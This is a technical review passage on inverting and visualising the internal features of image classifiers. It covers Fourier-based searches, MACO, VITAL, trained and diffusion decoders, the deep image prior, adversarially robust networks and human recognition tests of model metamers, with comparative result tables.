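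Suppose one wave has 2 cycles across the image and another has 20. In photographs the broader wave is typically about ten times as strong, so its weight is ten times as large. The program applies the weight twice, once when it computes the gradient for z and again when it turns the new z into an image. With plain gradient steps, the ratio of the broader wave's change to the finer wave's is therefore 100 times what it would be in a search over pixels. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that evens out the step sizes, which reduces this factor to roughly ten.

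This method doesn't forbid any image or change which images have the highest activation. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently favors it. The new variables change the path of the search, so it may end at a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Their images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, which suggests that the search had not finished. However, the new variables still seemed to reduce fine patterns without any other prior.

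They combined this search with several random transformations at each of 2,560 steps, including shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5%. The images, from a network called GoogLeNet, looked "a lot better" to them and took shape faster, but they acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult and give no measurements. Each wave covers the whole picture, which may make large structures easier to form. Like jitter, the transformations act on the whole image without rearranging its parts.

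### Fixing the strength of every wave

This approach worked less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. Fel and colleagues had not seen this in older networks such as VGG.

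Their method, MACO, removes the search's control over energy altogether. It writes each wave as z = r·e^{iφ}, where the magnitude r is the wave's strength and the phase φ is its position. The magnitudes are fixed at their averages over the ImageNet photographs, and the program searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})), with r fixed.

The program also takes a random crop and adds a little noise at each step.

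The earlier L2 penalty and β = 2 smoothness penalty depend only on the strengths of the waves. MACO fixes these strengths, so each penalty has the same value for every candidate image, and there is no longer a prior strength to adjust. MACO makes the overall balance of coarse and fine detail realistic, but it adds no information about layout because it leaves the phases, which determine where edges and objects appear, to the network.

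Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on three networks. One measure was FID, which compares the features of generated images with those of real photographs and is lower when they are more alike. On a transformer called FlexiViT, MACO scored 231 and the method of Olah and colleagues scored 250. On the convolutional network ResNetV2, the scores were 313 and 318. The differences were much larger when other networks were used to classify the images. VGG16 correctly labelled 90% of the MACO images made from ResNetV2, but only 20% of those made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

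Part of the improvement came from the random crops and noise. The next table shows results from a separate test on FlexiViT, where lower is better in both columns. The plausibility distance measures how far an image's features are from those of real photographs of the class.

| Method | Plausibility distance | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| MACO without crops, noise or transparency mask | 707.3 | 324.5 |
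| Fourier search with random transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier search alone | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Without the extra steps, MACO was slightly better than the plain Fourier search on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Fixing the magnitudes seems to help mainly when combined with crops and noise.

They also tested 174 people. Participants saw images made for a class, then two copies of one photograph with a different part covered in each, and chose which copy would activate the class unit more. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen images from the earlier method. The earlier images gave no significant advantage over seeing none. However, participants could succeed by recognising an important part, so the test is weak evidence about whether the parts were well arranged.

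Fel and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualisations often contain repeated patterns and unimportant elements. To address this, they use a transparency mask, which averages the size of the gradients during the search and fades out areas that had little effect on the network, but doesn't move anything. They also warn that a realistic image need not be a good explanation, because the constraint that makes it realistic would hide a network's reliance on unnatural frequencies.

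MACO can also invert codes, and Fel and colleagues show a few examples from a late layer of a transformer without measuring the error. The search generally cannot reach the original photograph, because MACO fixes the magnitudes to an average that differs from the photograph's own. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) avoids this problem by starting from a photograph and fixing the magnitudes to that photograph's values. Its results were still slightly noisier and had less contrast than those of an ordinary Fourier search, which it attributes to MACO being "over-constrained" for this purpose.

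### Matching the features of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses repetition more directly. It collects about 50 reference photographs, either random members of a class or image patches that strongly activate a hidden unit. It then searches for an image in which each channel's activations are distributed as they are in the references, rather than one that maximises a unit's activation.

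To compare distributions, the program sorts the activations of each channel. Suppose a channel responds to beaks and has four positions. Each reference photograph contains one beak, somewhere, so the sorted activations are (8, 0, 0, 0). If the generated image has two weaker beaks, with activations (5, 0, 0, 6), the program assigns the largest reference value to the position that is already strongest. The target becomes (0, 0, 0, 8), and the mean squared difference is

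(5² + 0² + 0² + 2²)/4 = 7.25.

The search removes the first beak and strengthens the second. An activation maximiser would have been happy to keep both.

Sorting discards the positions, however, so a single beak in any of the four positions has a loss of zero. The method controls how many beaks there are but not where they appear, except indirectly through channels that respond to larger arrangements. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not appear in an image of its beak. They still add total variation and an L2 penalty at very low strength to remove noise.

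To test whether the images were recognisable, they used CLIP to classify each one. The table gives the share of images for which CLIP's top prediction was correct.

| Network | Fourier search | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

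DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, came closest on ResNet50 with 29.9%. In a user study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images as better matches for class names and reference photographs. When participants described images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class.

These are large improvements, but the reference photographs supply much of the information. A set of bird photographs shows which colours, textures and parts belong in the picture, whereas a smoothness penalty contains no such information. The same method would be hard to interpret as an inversion, because references chosen for their similarity to the original would already reveal much of its content.

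Layout remained a problem even with this help. Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they compared, including their own VITAL, handle complex spatial arrangements poorly. Viewers had difficulty with VITAL's images of vacuum cleaners and ambulances. Its Persian cat from ResNet50 and its husky from ViT-L-32 had unrealistic structures, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to the loss of local detail when the search matches distributions.

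## From 2015: trained decoders and untrained networks in place of the penalty

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to turn AlexNet's codes back into images. The decoder learns what photographs look like from examples instead of relying on a hand-made prior. Later work used trained networks as priors in the search, and in 2017 even an untrained network gave much clearer images than the smoothness penalty.

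### The average of the matching photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, whose weights stayed fixed, and trained a separate decoder f for each layer. Training minimises the average of

‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

over the photographs x. This is the squared difference between each photograph and the decoder's output, pixel by pixel. There is no feature loss and no hand-made penalty.

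The decoder for fc8 passes the 1,000 scores through three fully connected layers and reshapes the result into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. Five more layers each double the width of the grid and apply 5 × 5 filters, producing a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels at the end. Training took between 15 and 60 passes through ImageNet, depending on the layer being inverted. Once trained, a decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per inversion, compared with the 6 seconds Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their search on a graphics processor.

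A decoder has only one output for each code, even if many photographs share it. Suppose two equally common photographs share a code, and the beak is on the left in one, (1, 0), and on the right in the other, (0, 1). Always choosing the left beak gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. The output (0.5, 0.5) always gives an error of 0.5, so the decoder learns to output two faint beaks. If nine in ten photographs with this code have the beak on the left, the best output is (0.9, 0.1).

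In general, the best output is the average of all natural images that could have produced the code, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. Blur in this average shows which details the code does not determine, and a clear patch of colour shows a feature that most photographs with that code share. The faint double beaks from a search are harder to interpret, because the smoothness penalty alone can favour them.

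Tekalp (2026), in *Image Modeling*, describes the same effect in image restoration. The estimate with the lowest squared error is an average of the plausible images, so it loses fine texture. A single plausible image drawn at random looks sharper but is less accurate.

### Colour and position down to fc8

The decoders' reconstructions from convolutional layers look very similar to the originals but gradually lose fine detail in deeper layers. Quality drops visibly between conv5 and fc6. Reconstructions from fc7 and fc8 are blurry, but large objects have about the right colours and positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same layers are sharper, but Dosovitskiy and Brox found colour and position "completely lost" in them.

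In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox described the pixel-space error at fc6 as roughly twice the error at conv5. Their 2016 paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, gave errors of 51% at fc6 and 35% at conv5, which is closer to one and a half times. It also introduced a sharper decoder. In the table, 100% is the average distance between two different test photographs, or between their codes. "Conv5" here includes the pooling step after it.

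| Layer | Search, pixel error | Search, feature error | 2015 decoder, pixel error | 2016 decoder, pixel error | 2016 decoder, feature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 71% | 19% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| fc6 | 80% | 19% | 51% | 55% | 48% |
| fc7 | 82% | 16% | 56% | 61% | 45% |
| fc8 | 84% | 9% | 58% | 63% | 29% |

A decoder that always returned the average photograph, whatever the code, would have a pixel-space error of about 71%, because two unrelated photographs are about √2 times as far from each other as each is from the average. The 2015 decoder's error of 58% at fc8 is only modestly better. The search does no better than the average photograph at any of the four layers, even at conv5, where its images are recognisable.

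Pixel-space error also penalises any definite guess. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a zebra pattern, where shifting the stripes by one stripe's width produces twice the error of a plain grey image. More generally, a photograph drawn at random from those that share a code has √2 times the error of their average. If the 2015 decoder is close to the best possible, the random photograph's error would be about 82% at fc8, almost the same as the search's 84%. The search's high error is therefore weak evidence that it lost the layout, and looking at the pictures gives better evidence.

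### HOG, where the two measures disagree

Feature-space error and pixel-space error also rank methods differently on HOG. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search matched HOG codes far better than the earlier program HOGgle, but Dosovitskiy and Brox measured pixel-space errors of 63% for the search, 61% for HOGgle and 24% for their own decoder.

HOG leaves out absolute brightness, and Dosovitskiy and Brox computed it from grey versions of the photographs, so it had no colour either. Getting brightness and colour right therefore doesn't improve a search's match to the features, but the decoder can infer them from the image content. It usually coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, often left people grey, and sometimes produced a wrong colour.

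The decoder also reproduced dark and bright regions well. One experiment tested whether any trace of brightness had survived in the features. Multiplying the input's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the reconstruction, so the decoder must have inferred the brightness from the pattern of edges and from what it had learned about photographs.

### What classification training discards

Fc6 has far fewer numbers than the image, so some of the blur in its reconstructions could come simply from its size. To estimate how much, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same architecture. In an autoencoder, the encoder (here the AlexNet part) is trained together with the decoder, so it can learn to keep whatever helps to rebuild the image.

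The autoencoder's errors from the higher layers were much lower than those from ordinary AlexNet codes. It reconstructed the image almost perfectly from conv5, and its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than AlexNet's. Since the codes have the same number of values in both cases, the difference is an estimate of how much image information AlexNet loses because it learned to classify.

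They then damaged the codes to find out where the remaining information was. Making the code binary, by replacing every non-zero feature with the same positive value, hardly changed the reconstructions at fc6 and fc7. Setting a random half of the features to zero did more harm. Removing only the weaker half of the active features and then making the rest binary also did little harm.

So nearly all the recoverable information at these two layers is in which of the stronger features are active, rather than in their exact values. The autoencoders' codes were very sensitive to the same changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the difference to AlexNet's training, which combined classification with dropout, which randomly switches features off.

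For fc8, they changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. The decoder recovered each version's colour from its class scores. Setting the five largest scores to zero changed the reconstruction little, while the decoder recovered little of the image from those five scores alone. Most of the information about the picture is therefore in the scores of classes to which AlexNet assigns low probability. This makes sense, since a green apple and a red one may both get the label "apple" but differ in what else they resemble.

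### How the search can miss a position that the code contains

If fc8 does contain an object's rough position, as the decoder's results suggest, it seems odd that an image with the object in the wrong place can match the code to within 8.5%. There are at least three possible explanations.

One explanation is that the remaining error is too large to determine the position. If moving a bird across the picture changes the code by only 5% of the distance between unrelated photographs, a match to within 8.5% can't determine where the bird is. Comparing the codes of photographs and shifted copies would test this directly, but neither the 2014 paper nor the 2015 one reports this comparison. Giving all active features the same value changes the code a lot, yet the decoder still recovered the picture from these binary codes. This is evidence against the explanation at fc6 and fc7, but the evidence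 is weaker at fc8.

The position might also be in components too small to affect the feature loss much. The test with the five largest scores seems to support this, but many small scores can together make up a large part of the code. If five scores were 15 and the other 995 were typically about 3, the smaller scores would make up nearly 90% of the code's squared length, and a search would have to fit them. The part of each score that depends on position could still be tiny, but then this explanation is the same as the first, with the signal spread over hundreds of scores.

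The remaining explanation is that images unlike any photograph can match the code, even exactly. Suppose a code has two features,

L + R and L − R + 10t,

where L and R are the strengths of a left and a right beak, and t is the strength of a fine pattern that never occurs in photographs. The factor of 10 is there because such patterns can affect a network strongly. A photograph with one beak on the left has the code (1, 1). In photographs t is always 0, so only L = 1 and R = 0 fit this code, and a decoder trained on photographs will put the beak on the left.

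A search can also vary t. Among the images that match the code exactly, the one with the lowest penalty L² + R² + t² has L = 0.51, R = 0.49 and t = 0.10. It shows two faint beaks and a barely visible pattern, and its penalty is about 0.51, compared with 1 for the original. Weakening the prior doesn't help. Making the penalty on the fine pattern 100 times as strong gives L = 0.83 and R = 0.17, which is closer to the original but still has a second beak.

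This explanation can hold even if no error remains, and the unnatural images that Mahendran and Vedaldi found with a weak prior are direct evidence that the kind of image it requires exists. It is therefore the best supported of the three, but it doesn't rule out the others.

Giving the trained decoder the codes of the search's scrambled images could separate the two explanations. If the decoder put the objects in the right places, the codes would still contain the position, and the unnatural images would be the explanation. If it returned scrambled pictures, the remaining error must have removed the position. In 2019, researchers began to use another test, based on networks trained to ignore faint patterns.

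### How much comes from the training data

A decoder that colours grass green from grey features has learned about photographs in general, so some of its output doesn't come from the code. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this with made-up codes, drawing each feature at random, independently of the others, from the values it takes in real codes. The decoder produced something like abstract art from random conv5 codes, but somewhat realistic images from random codes for the fully connected layers. Autoencoders produced much less natural images from random codes.

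Switching on a single fc8 unit and setting the rest to zero produced a picture that resembled an average of all the images in that unit's class. Only some of these pictures were recognisable.

However, the prior can't explain the colours of the apples. The same decoder returned red, green or blue apples depending on the code, and blue apples are rare in photographs, so the difference must have come from fc8. The same reasoning applies to position if moving an object to the other side of the input picture also moves it in the reconstruction. Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 paper shows examples in which both position and colour can be recovered from deep layers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

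Even then, the code may contain position only indirectly. A photograph with a high score for "seashore" probably has sky at the top and water below, and a decoder can learn such regularities even if no feature records position. The code would still contain information about position in ordinary photographs, but a decoder that relied on these regularities could get an unusual picture wrong.

### Sharper decoders

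The average of several pre-images need not be a pre-image itself. In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder for fc6 with the pixel loss alone, then computed the fc6 features of its blurry outputs. The pixel-space error was 46%, lower than that of any other method they list for fc6, but the feature-space error was 79%. Measured by AlexNet's features, a blurry picture was almost as different from the original as an unrelated photograph would be.

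Their new decoder minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img.

L_img is the squared pixel error from before. L_feat is the squared distance between the features of the output and those of the original photograph, usually taken from AlexNet's conv5. L_adv comes from a third network, the discriminator, which takes the place of a hand-made prior. The discriminator learns to tell the decoder's outputs from real photographs, while the decoder learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real.

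Removing the losses one at a time showed what each contributes. With only the pixel and adversarial losses, the images were sharp but showed objects that were not in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blur satisfies both losses. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Without the pixel loss, the method worked well, but the images had artefacts at the borders and training was less stable.

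The complete decoder produced nearly perfect pictures from conv5. Its pictures from the fully connected layers preserved the main colours and the positions of large objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed the outputs back through AlexNet and decoded them again, several times. The pictures changed little, whereas those from a decoder trained with only the pixel loss quickly drifted from the original.

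At fc8, this decoder's feature-space error was 29%, compared with 9% for the search. The search's scrambled images therefore match the code better than the decoder's natural-looking images, which have roughly the right layout.

A sharp output also hides uncertainty that a blurry one would show. The decoder gives one picture per code, and Dosovitskiy and Brox note that adding random noise to its input would not produce varied pre-images. The training data contain only one photograph for each code, so the loss does not reward variety.

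### A trained generator inside the search

A decoder can also serve as the prior for a search. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used the sharper decoders for activation maximisation. Their program changes the decoder's input y instead of changing pixels:

y* = argmax [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖].

G is the decoder, which they call a generator, and h is the activation of the chosen unit. The gradient runs back from the unit to the image and through G to y, while both networks' weights stay fixed. The search can only find images that G can produce. They used a small λ of 0.005 and kept every feature of y between zero and an upper limit based on the codes of real photographs. This limit improved the images substantially.

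Nguyen and colleagues tried generators for two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The convolutional-layer generators mostly produced repeated fragments, much like the hand-made priors. The fc6 generator gave the best images, with one coherent object in a plausible setting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each convolutional feature controls only a small region, so the search adjusts the regions separately without determining how many robins, for example, the image should contain. Every fc6 feature affects the whole image. The ranking of layers is the reverse of that for inverting the codes of real photographs, where convolutional layers usually give more faithful results.

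Nguyen and colleagues conclude that even AlexNet's last layer captures a good deal of an object's global structure. They compared the generated images with the nearest training photographs and found no sign that the generator had memorised them. Image quality fell when they used the same generator on GoogLeNet and fell further on ResNet, whose design differs more from AlexNet's. The generator may suit AlexNet best because it learned from AlexNet's codes, but they also suggest that deep networks may pass gradients back less well. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

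### An untrained network as the prior

The difficulty with all these decoders is telling the training data's contribution from the code's. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, avoided it by using a network that has never seen a photograph. They start with a convolutional network f with random weights θ and give it a fixed input z, filled with random noise. For inversion, the program minimises

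‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖²

by changing θ. At each step f produces an image, AlexNet computes its code, and backpropagation carries the difference through AlexNet and then through f. The program updates f's weights instead of the pixels. The final image is f_θ(z), and the program repeats the whole process from new random weights for each photograph.

It isn't obvious why this should act as a prior. The network has about two million weights, more than ten times the number of colour values in an AlexNet input, so it can produce almost any image, including static. To find out which images it fits most easily, Ulyanov and colleagues trained it to reproduce a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the photograph much faster than the shuffled pixels or the pure noise.

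The prior therefore lies in how quickly the search forms different patterns, and stopping early is part of the method. In one test, a heavily compressed picture came out clean after 2,400 steps, but the compression artefacts had returned after 50,000. Like the search over waves, this method changes the variables of the search so that fine patterns form more slowly but can still appear.

Ulyanov and colleagues compared the untrained network with the smoothness penalty and the 2015 decoder on AlexNet layers from conv1 to fc8. They report "dramatically improved image clarity" over the smoothness penalty. The difference was greatest at deep layers such as fc6 and fc7, where the penalty produced noisy images but the untrained network often still produced interpretable ones. They also considered their images more informative than the decoder's, which tended towards an average.

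The comparison was by eye, with no measurements of feature-space or pixel-space error, so it doesn't show how often the objects were in the right places. It still shows that the prior caused some of the poor quality of the 2014 images, since the codes were of the same kind and neither prior had learned from data. The recognisable objects in the new images therefore can't come from training photographs.

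But the untrained network has its own biases. It applies the same filters at every position, and Ulyanov and colleagues relate the method to priors that favor pictures in which similar patches recur. Such a prior would not penalize a second beak. Ulyanov and colleagues also didn't expect the method to fill large holes whose content depends on knowing what an object looks like, such as part of a face.

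Onoo and colleagues chose this prior for their 2025 experiments with noisy codes to avoid biases from training data. They found similar results without it when they adjusted pixels directly from a random start for the same 10,000 steps. The test covered all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19 but not the fully connected layers, where the choice of prior had mattered most in the AlexNet comparison. It also did not include a smoothness penalty.

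In a second test, they removed VGG19 instead of the prior. They added noise to the photographs and fitted the untrained network to the noisy pixels. The table gives the highest noise level, measured as one minus the correlation, at which the result stayed within 0.1 of the clean photograph. The layer names come from VGG19, which has several convolutional layers in each of its five blocks.

| Where the noise was added | Noise tolerated |
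|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.32 |
| conv1_1 | 0.81 |
| conv2_1 | 0.78 |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 |

The untrained network thus removes a fair amount of noise without a classifier. That is not enough to explain the results for the first three blocks, but the figure for conv4_1 varied so much between photographs that it is not clearly above the figure for pixels. The method was also unstable on CLIP, where it often returned an image of a single colour.

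*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) applied the untrained network to DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. DINOv2 produces a summary vector for the whole image as well as features for separate patches. Inverting the summary vector for a photograph of a dog gave the right texture and general content but not the dog's pose or position. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's training, which rewards similar summaries for cropped and flipped copies of an image. That is plausible, but AlexNet's fc8 also seemed to contain no information about position until a trained decoder recovered some from it.

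### Diffusion decoders

The most recent decoders use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Because the starting noise varies, these decoders can return a different sharp image each time instead of one blurred average. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) kept a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model fixed and trained an attached copy of some of its parts to steer it with a classifier's features. They always used the same text prompt, a generic request for a high-quality image.

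They used the last features that still have a spatial grid, which in ResNet50 is 7 × 7 with 2,048 channels. For comparison, they also trained decoders on the average over all grid positions, which these networks compute before assigning a label. They tested ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2 on 10,000 photographs.

| Measure | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
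|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity, from the grid | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Feature similarity, from the average | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same top label, from the grid | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Same top label, from the average | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Intended label, from the class name alone | 68% | 71% | 72% |

Feature similarity is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Images reconstructed from the grid had the right composition for all three networks, and for ConvNeXt and SwinV2 they also had very similar colours and fine details. Images reconstructed from the average often showed the right kind of scene but not its composition.

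For the last row, the diffusion model generated images from a description of the class, without any features. Their labels were right about as often as those of the grid reconstructions from ResNet50. Agreement on the label is therefore weak evidence that a decoder has recovered a particular photograph.

The loss of layout after averaging doesn't contradict the findings for AlexNet, because an average weights all grid positions equally, while fc6 has different weights for different positions. An average can retain position only if the features already differ from place to place.

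Decoders for other networks confirm that features arranged in a grid keep a lot of the image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trained decoders on frozen encoders such as DINOv2 and got reconstructions at least as good as those from a standard autoencoder built for the purpose. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) turned an image generator into an inverter for DINOv2. Its better version had a typical pixel error of about 14% of the brightness range. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used reconstructions to rank encoders and found that those trained on image-based tasks keep significantly more of the image than those trained on other tasks, such as matching pictures with captions. Ranking encoders this way is safer than judging a single reconstruction, because all the decoders can draw on similar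 training data.

A strong prior can also create structure that the features lack. *Do You Remember?* (2026) trained a diffusion decoder on the internal features of a language model that had received images of faces. The outputs had a blurred facial outline, a neck in the right place and a plausible skin tone. A controlled experiment showed that this structure came from the decoder's prior, although it had seemed to come from the features.

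Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, raise another objection, which is that nothing checks whether a trained decoder's output has the target features it received as input. When they tested an earlier diffusion decoder, it produced plausible images whose features were far from the target.

Their alternative brings back the feature loss. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise ε in the current image z. The program uses this prediction to estimate the finished image x̂, computes its features and changes the prediction to

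ε′ = ε + w∇‖Φ(x̂) − Φ₀‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to z and w sets the strength of the correction. This is close to the 2014 objective, with a diffusion model in place of the smoothness penalty. It requires no new training, so the same program works for different networks. The early steps largely determine the layout, so the program repeats each of the first five 1,000 times and later ones only eight times.

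Shirahama and colleagues tested the method on CLIP and ResNet-50 with 200 photographs. From each run, they kept the image whose features came closest to the target. Some results for CLIP still had serious faults. One image lacked a rocking chair, one of the main objects in the original, and another showed a wolf with impossible anatomy. The missing chair could mean that CLIP's features barely encode it, or that the search stopped before it found a better match.

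## 2019 to 2023: robust networks and human recognition tests

In 2019, researchers at MIT reconstructed images from late-layer features by gradient descent, with no image prior. The images from ordinary networks still looked much like the starting image, while those from networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations were recognisable versions of the target photograph. Another MIT group showed similar images to people, who could rarely name the object when the image came from a late layer of an ordinary network. The quality of a reconstruction therefore depends on the network's training as well as on the prior.

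### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L_θ(x, y) over photographs x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each photograph:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y)].

The program first holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss (the inner maximum), keeping the length of the total change δ to at most ε. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed photographs (the outer minimum). *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven pixel steps per weight update and set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of that length alters each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

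They trained ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet and on a restricted version that groups some of the classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". The last column of the table gives the accuracy on test photographs altered by a similar search for harmful changes.

| Image collection | Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy after harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
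| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |

Adversarial training makes the network far more robust, but on the full collection it costs 18 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

### Inversion with no prior

Engstrom and colleagues inverted the penultimate layer, whose features feed directly into the class scores. In ResNet-50 these features are averaged over all grid positions, so they no longer form a grid. The researchers changed a starting image, either another photograph or random noise, over 10,000 steps to minimise the Euclidean distance between its features and the target photograph's. This distance is essentially the 2014 feature loss without the prior.

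With a standard network, the search easily found an image whose code nearly matched the target's, but the image often looked almost the same as the starting one. The same search with a robust network gave images whose main content resembled the target, though not exactly, and different starting images led to similar results. The method also worked for photographs of classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns, so the robust network's inversions can't just be generic pictures of the classes it learned.

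Another test limited how far the search could move from the starting image. With standard networks, the search came close to the target code within a short distance, but with robust networks it matched the code well only when the allowed distance was much larger than 3, the limit used in training. Even when a tight limit prevented a good match, some recognisable features of the target appeared in the image.

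Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and didn't measure whether objects were in the right places. An image with the right object in the wrong position could still count as similar in content, so the experiment provides less evidence about layout than about recognisability.

### How robustness removes unnatural matches

The earlier beak example shows why robustness could have this effect. Its features are L + R and L − R + 10t, where L and R are the left and right beaks and t is the fine pattern that never occurs in photographs. Suppose the starting image has one beak on the right (L = 0, R = 1, t = 0) and the target has one beak on the left. The first feature already matches, but the second has to rise from −1 to 1.

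In a linear network like this one, plain gradient descent with small steps ends at the matching image closest to the starting image. The table compares the original network with one that responds only weakly to the fine pattern.

| Weight on the fine pattern | Left beak | Right beak | Fine pattern | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.41 |

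In the first network, the search adds a faint pattern and leaves the beak on the right. That pattern has little effect on the second network, so the search has to move the beak. Both images match the target code exactly, and neither search used a prior.

Large weights on such patterns let a tiny change in the image alter the label, so adversarial training discourages them. More generally, if a pixel change of length r can move the code by at most Kr, then closing a gap of D between two codes takes a pixel change of length at least D/K. A small K therefore rules out matches close to the starting image, including those that only add a faint pattern, but it doesn't rule out large unnatural changes.

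Adversarial training also does not set K directly. It lowers the loss for changes of length up to ε around the training photographs, and the theory guarantees nothing about searches that go much further. Experiments showed the improvement over those longer distances.

These results make it harder to blame poor inversions on the prior alone. The standard and robust networks had the same architecture and were inverted with the same search, so the difference in their inversions came from their weights. But a robust network computes different codes, so its good inversions don't show that a standard network's codes contain the same information, or that AlexNet's fc6 features contain an object's position.

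Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on the features, because people ignore the small image changes used in that training. In that sense, the prior has moved from the search into the network's training. They prefer this partly because a prior in the search may hide features that the network uses.

Robustness also helps when a trained decoder inverts the features. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple decoder that mirrors the encoder's architecture. The decoder gave better reconstructions from a robust encoder than from a standard one.

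### Asking people to name the images

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to a person. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same features at one layer as a natural image or sound does, so it is a pre-image of those features. The new part of the work was testing whether people could recognise model metamers. They recognised those from early layers but not those from deeper ones.

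In 2023, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues published a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their program starts from white noise and minimises the feature-space error over 24,000 steps, with no prior. If the chosen layer ends in a ReLU, the program also passes the gradient through for negative inputs so that the search doesn't get stuck.

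Before anyone saw a metamer, its features had to match the target's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs from the training data, and the network had to give it the same label as the original. These checks make it unlikely that failed searches explain the results. Among the metamers that passed, match quality also didn't predict which ones people could recognise.

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear" and "clock". Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In a laboratory pilot, participants named 89% of unaltered photographs correctly. The table lists the main image experiments.

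| Networks | Participants | Recognition of late-layer metamers |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard networks | 22 | Near chance |
| Five networks trained on larger collections | 21 | Near chance |
| Self-supervised ResNet50 networks, trained without labels | 21 | Approached chance |
| Networks trained on images with altered textures | 21 | No better than standard training |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 20 | Better than standard, but incomplete |
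| Adversarially trained AlexNet | 20 | Better than standard, but incomplete |

Metamers from the early layers were generally fully recognisable and looked much like the originals. Recognition then fell from layer to layer. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so nothing suggests they saw a related object. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, where 20 listeners identified words much better in the early-layer metamers than in the late-layer ones. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extended the test to networks that process graphs.

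Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable with every variant that Feather and colleagues tried, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. However, more robust networks didn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

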